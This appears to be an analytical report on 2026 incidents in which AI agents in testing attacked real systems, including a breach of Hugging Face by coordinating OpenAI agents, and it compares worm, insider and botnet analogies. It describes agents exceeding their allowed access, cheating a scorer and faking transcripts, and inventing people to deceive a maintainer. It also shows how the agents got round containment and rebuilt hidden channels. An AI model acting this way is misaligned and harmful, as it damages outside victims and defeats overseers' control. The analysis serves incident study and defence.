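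A separate test also usually starts from a clean state. When Guan and colleagues tested whether their worm could install its own model, they gave it administrator access at the start. In a real attack, the agent would arrive with a long record of earlier steps, perhaps on a machine it had already damaged. Air and colleagues found that when a run failed after the second agent had started, it was usually because the agent ran out of working memory or a file transfer took too long. These problems are more likely over a long series of steps than in a short test of one skill.

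Testing an agent on the whole attack path avoids these problems, but the test still measures only ability unless the agent chooses the path on its own. An agent that completes every stage when told to, as in Palisade's test, may never attempt the first stage without instructions.

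## Which analogy fits what AI agents did to real systems in 2026?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute each disclosed that AI agents they were testing had attacked other people's systems. The testers had told the agents to break into different targets. These agents are a fairer test of which analogy fits than the laboratory worms, which came from experiments built around one of the analogies.

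### The attack on Hugging Face

ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. An agent proves it has broken into its target by retrieving a piece of secret text called a flag. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. It ran each in a sandbox and meant to cut them off from the internet and from one another.

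The agents could still reach an internal store of software packages, and some found they could leave notes for each other there. Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the store as a message board between 8 and 13 July, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. Most of these agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

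Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the required way. Within hours, they worked out how to produce the flag for any task without using the flaw. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, so they began looking for ways to fool it. OpenAI was not running that check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

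On 10 July, an agent found working credentials exposed on the internet for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents targeted the company for private data that might reveal how the scorer worked. They got into its production systems the next day, and about 700 agents joined the attack. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They had administrative access to several groups of machines within 13 hours of taking over the first machine. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

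Hugging Face did not know who was responsible when it reported the intrusion to law enforcement and disclosed it on 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was affected. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its agents until 20 July, after a separate security alert.

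### Three breaches that Anthropic found in its records

Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs in response to OpenAI's disclosure. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organisations. Claude had to find a flag in a fictional setting and was told in its prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that supplied the test environment.

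In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which was publicly available for about an hour and ran on 15 systems. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the sixth run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

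The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real in all four runs and carried on. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026. The research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. These results fit Anthropic's suggestion that newer models behave better, but two of the three models had only one run each, and Anthropic says it would need more testing to be confident.

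### Invented people in a British government test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. It deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from a single run, so it acted outside its task in 1 of 35 runs (3 per cent). Mythos 5 did so in 9 of 43 (21 per cent). These figures are a poor basis for comparing the models, because a single Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts and files it left behind.

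That agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people online and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Mythos 5 had also mistaken two unconnected software developers for legitimate targets because of coincidental matches in its research.

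### The three cases compared

| Feature | OpenAI's agents | Anthropic's agents | Agents tested by AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access granted | A sandbox and a software store | A sandbox, with internet access left open by mistake | A sandbox and open internet access |
| Access taken | The internet, other people's accounts, Hugging Face's production systems | Systems of three organisations | Accounts under false identities; the most serious attacks failed |
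| Copied its own model | Not established | No | Not established |
| Coordination | About 1,200 agents on a shared message board | Not established | Later agents reused what an earlier one left |
| Resources gained | Credentials, storage and control of 41 Hugging Face machines | Credentials and data; an attempt to get money failed | Online accounts; money and computing not established |
| Adaptation | Built a new message board after OpenAI wiped the old one | Looked for other ways in when the intended target was unreachable | Disguised its earlier activity when challenged |
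| Apparent goal | A passing score on the assigned test | The flag in the assigned test | Solving the assigned challenge |

The insider analogy fits how these agents started, because a tester had given each one access, on purpose or by mistake. The botnet analogy fits part of the Hugging Face attack. The worm analogy fits worst. The agents resembled a state hacking group more in their methods than in their goals.

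### What spread, if not the model?

Anthropic says none of its agents copied itself out of the test. OpenAI's account of what its agents took from Hugging Face lists credentials, data and code, but no model weights. OpenAI's agents had little need to copy themselves, because the company was already launching thousands of them.

The attack grew by recruiting agents that OpenAI had already started. METR counted 53 agents posting on the main message board three hours after its first message, and 76 after six hours. If the board started with one agent, the number doubled about every 31 minutes in the first three hours, then slowed to a rate that would take six hours to double it. A worm's growth slows this much when it runs out of machines to infect, but this board had reached only a tiny fraction of the agents in the experiments. Many more joined on 10 and 11 July, as OpenAI launched further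 batches. The number of attackers therefore depended partly on OpenAI's schedule, whereas a worm makes its own copies.

The message board had more in common with AgentWorm, the text that spread between OpenClaw agents, because reading messages led agents to take part and post more. Techniques spread this way too. One agent set up a personal mailbox on the board, and others copied it. But the first message was a request for help from an agent with an impossible task, not an attack. Agents that found the board were often delighted, and one wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board".

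In two other incidents, an agent produced software or text that could take effect without further action by the agent. The package that Mythos 5 published was ordinary malware, and Anthropic does not describe it as copying itself. In the British test, an agent planted hidden instructions where it expected other AI systems to read them. A text worm like Morris-II starts the same way, but it also needs instructions that make each victim pass it on.

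### Misusing access that somebody had granted

OpenAI's agents were using legitimate access for unapproved purposes weeks before the attack. In May, agents in training created an earlier message board with credentials that OpenAI had issued for installing software, so they did not have to exploit any flaw. The agents in the British test likewise had permission to use the internet, but not to deceive people with it.

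But an insider-threat programme mainly protects the organisation that grants access, and most of the victims in these cases were outside it. A closer human parallel is a security consultant who is hired to attack a client's network but breaks into someone else's. At first, Opus 4.7 was like a consultant who had mistaken the target. Once it recognised that the company was real, it was more like an insider who knowingly exceeds the limits of the job.

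METR found that many of OpenAI's agents also acknowledged that Hugging Face was out of scope for their task. This rarely changed what they did, although one refused to join the attack because it considered it malicious. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using the stolen credentials.

Insiders are already hard to detect, and a hacking test makes this harder because attacking systems is the assigned work. On 27 June, an alert led OpenAI's responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were scanning the internal network, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Anthropic's breaches went unnoticed for longer. The earliest dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic had managed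 to reach had not detected them.

Narrower permissions, the standard precaution against insiders, did not contain OpenAI's agents. After discovering in early July that agents had taken over the software store, OpenAI removed a shared credential from new runs, blocked the flaws it knew about and wiped the message board. The first agents in METR's data started on the evening of 7 July, and within about 20 hours agents were communicating through the store again. They soon found another flaw that gave them internet access.

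The agents wrongly expected the scorer to read their transcripts and fail cheats, but this led many of them to plan how to hide their cheating instead of deterring them from it. At least 20 per cent showed a clear interest in altering their transcripts, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked entries, all apparently small trials. In the cases METR saw, the agents wanted to deceive the automated scorer, not a person. Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed an executive less often when it said it was in a test, but OpenAI's agents knew they were in one and cheated anyway.

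### A botnet without an operator

In part of the attack at Hugging Face, the agents operated something very close to a botnet. The machines they had hijacked served as the bots, repeatedly collecting commands through a shared channel and returning the results.

The agents' relationship with one another was different, because they could propose tasks, object to them or refuse them. One agent that was running low on budget passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer then organised work for hundreds of others, but METR estimates that it issued only about 10 per cent of the assignments on the board while it was active. METR also examined 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour and found that only 25 gave an assignment or the division of labour as a reason for joining.

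The agents developed rules for reserving a job or vetoing somebody else's plan. After cases of impersonation, at least 19 of them set up cryptographic signatures to prove who had written a message. But their coordination was often poor. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal, received no reply and went ahead.

If an attack has no operator, it is unclear whom defenders would need to remove. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons METR could not determine. They included all 11 agents that METR's analysis ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, but the loss of the coordinators may not have been the cause, because many ordinary agents had also stopped and the search had found little that would help them fool the scorer. The remaining agents returned to OpenAI's software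 store and obtained administrator credentials the next day.

Wiping the message board had an equally limited effect. After OpenAI deleted it on 6 July, agents independently created two new ones. OpenAI explains that the research model was in training while the earlier board existed, and that its training sometimes reinforced the use of improvised channels. The model probably kept the habit after the messages were gone. Botnets have no counterpart to this, because their machines don't learn to build a new control channel from having used the last one.

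The agents also left behind files that allowed others to continue their work. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access to the store. An investigator who saw only the two intrusions might have wrongly inferred that a single persistent attacker had returned.

OpenAI finally stopped the agents by no longer running them, which it could have done at any time because they depended on its computers. It shut down the ExploitGym runs on 20 July, and by 23 July it had reported shutting down all work with that family of research models. However, it found one more version still running on 29 July.

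### Were the agents pursuing anything beyond the test?

Of the 100 agents that METR examined, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 wanted credentials or shared infrastructure. An agent could have several motives. In METR's analysis, the main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60 per cent of the agents, and finding solutions or records for about 30 per cent. OpenAI puts more emphasis on stealing solutions. The difference matters to defenders because an agent that wants solutions may leave after finding them, but one that wants to understand the scorer could keep searching indefinitely.

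The percentages are rough because METR had too many transcripts for people to read and relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. METR found that these agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. METR also could not question the research model directly, and OpenAI could remove confidential material from the published report. The Anthropic and AISI accounts had even less outside scrutiny when they appeared, since both organisations were still arranging for METR to review their incidents.

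All the accounts link the agents' goals to their tests. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and AISI says its agent acted to complete the challenge it had been set.

OpenAI's agents were trying to get credit for solving their tasks, even when they had found that they couldn't solve them, like a student who breaks into the examiner's office to pass an exam. "Completing the task" is too generous a description of their aim. Their instructions were to use one particular flaw, and OpenAI itself describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

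Several agents also gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that might help the others. Most of them thought they had already spoiled that chance, so they had little to lose, but one agreed to end its run early despite having a very large budget left. OpenAI attributes such cooperation to training in which models work together through an approved tool. The agents seem to have continued the habit in a group that nobody had authorised.

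Mythos 5's attempt to get money was also a means to an end. It needed a phone number to open an email account, and it needed the account to publish the package. When it found a free email service that did not require a number, it used that instead. The episode has a clearer purpose than the cryptocurrency mining by Alibaba's ROME agent, and it is evidence against any general interest in accumulating money.

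In some respects, the agents behaved like a state hacking group. They found new routes when old ones closed, and used credentials from one system to enter the next. The newcomer that had organised much of the work also seemed to turn away from Hugging Face after finding no connection to the test, even though the agents had gained extraordinary access there. An attacker with a specific goal would do the same, although METR notes that this agent may have run out of budget.

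However, the agents were less cautious than a hacking group would be. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about three days, and its size helped make it visible. When Hugging Face cut off their access, one agent concluded that the service was probably overloaded and decided to wait, whereas an experienced spy would have suspected discovery.

### Were these only badly run tests?

A sceptic could reasonably say that these incidents reveal more about careless testing than about AI agents. The testers had removed safeguards that customers' agents normally have, and some had set impossible tasks. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22 per cent) remain unsolved by any model in OpenAI's evaluations, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a task that some model had solved.

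OpenAI also ran preliminary experiments under more normal conditions, using the software and instructions it supplies to customers. This setup reduced a model's tendency to attack systems outside its task more than 100-fold in some cases. Anthropic found breaches in only six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed and regards them mainly as an operational failure.

This is good evidence that ordinary deployment is safer, but a low rate for each agent may not be enough when a company runs very many of them. If 1 per cent of agents would break out under test conditions and normal safeguards reduced that to one in 10,000, an average of three in every 30,000 independent agents would still break out, with a 95 per cent chance of at least one. At Hugging Face, hundreds of agents used a way in that one agent had found and shared. Three such agents would be much easier to stop than 700, but only if somebody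 noticed them.

The behaviour also arose outside hacking tests. On 8 May, an OpenAI agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on online documents it could not open, so it tried to break through the restrictions on its internet access to get them. Broken links and missing files are common in office work, so agents will meet impossible tasks outside laboratories too. But in the British test, some agents went beyond their task even when they had the instructions needed to solve it properly.

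The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. Some of these also happened in tests, so the count does not measure how often customers' agents misbehave, but it does make the Hugging Face attack harder to dismiss as a single accident.

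The agents attacked real systems, whatever they believed about them. Hugging Face had to investigate and contain an intrusion into its production systems, and a security company lost credentials to a program that an AI had published. The open-source maintainer was not taking part in a test either. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on people being vigilant.
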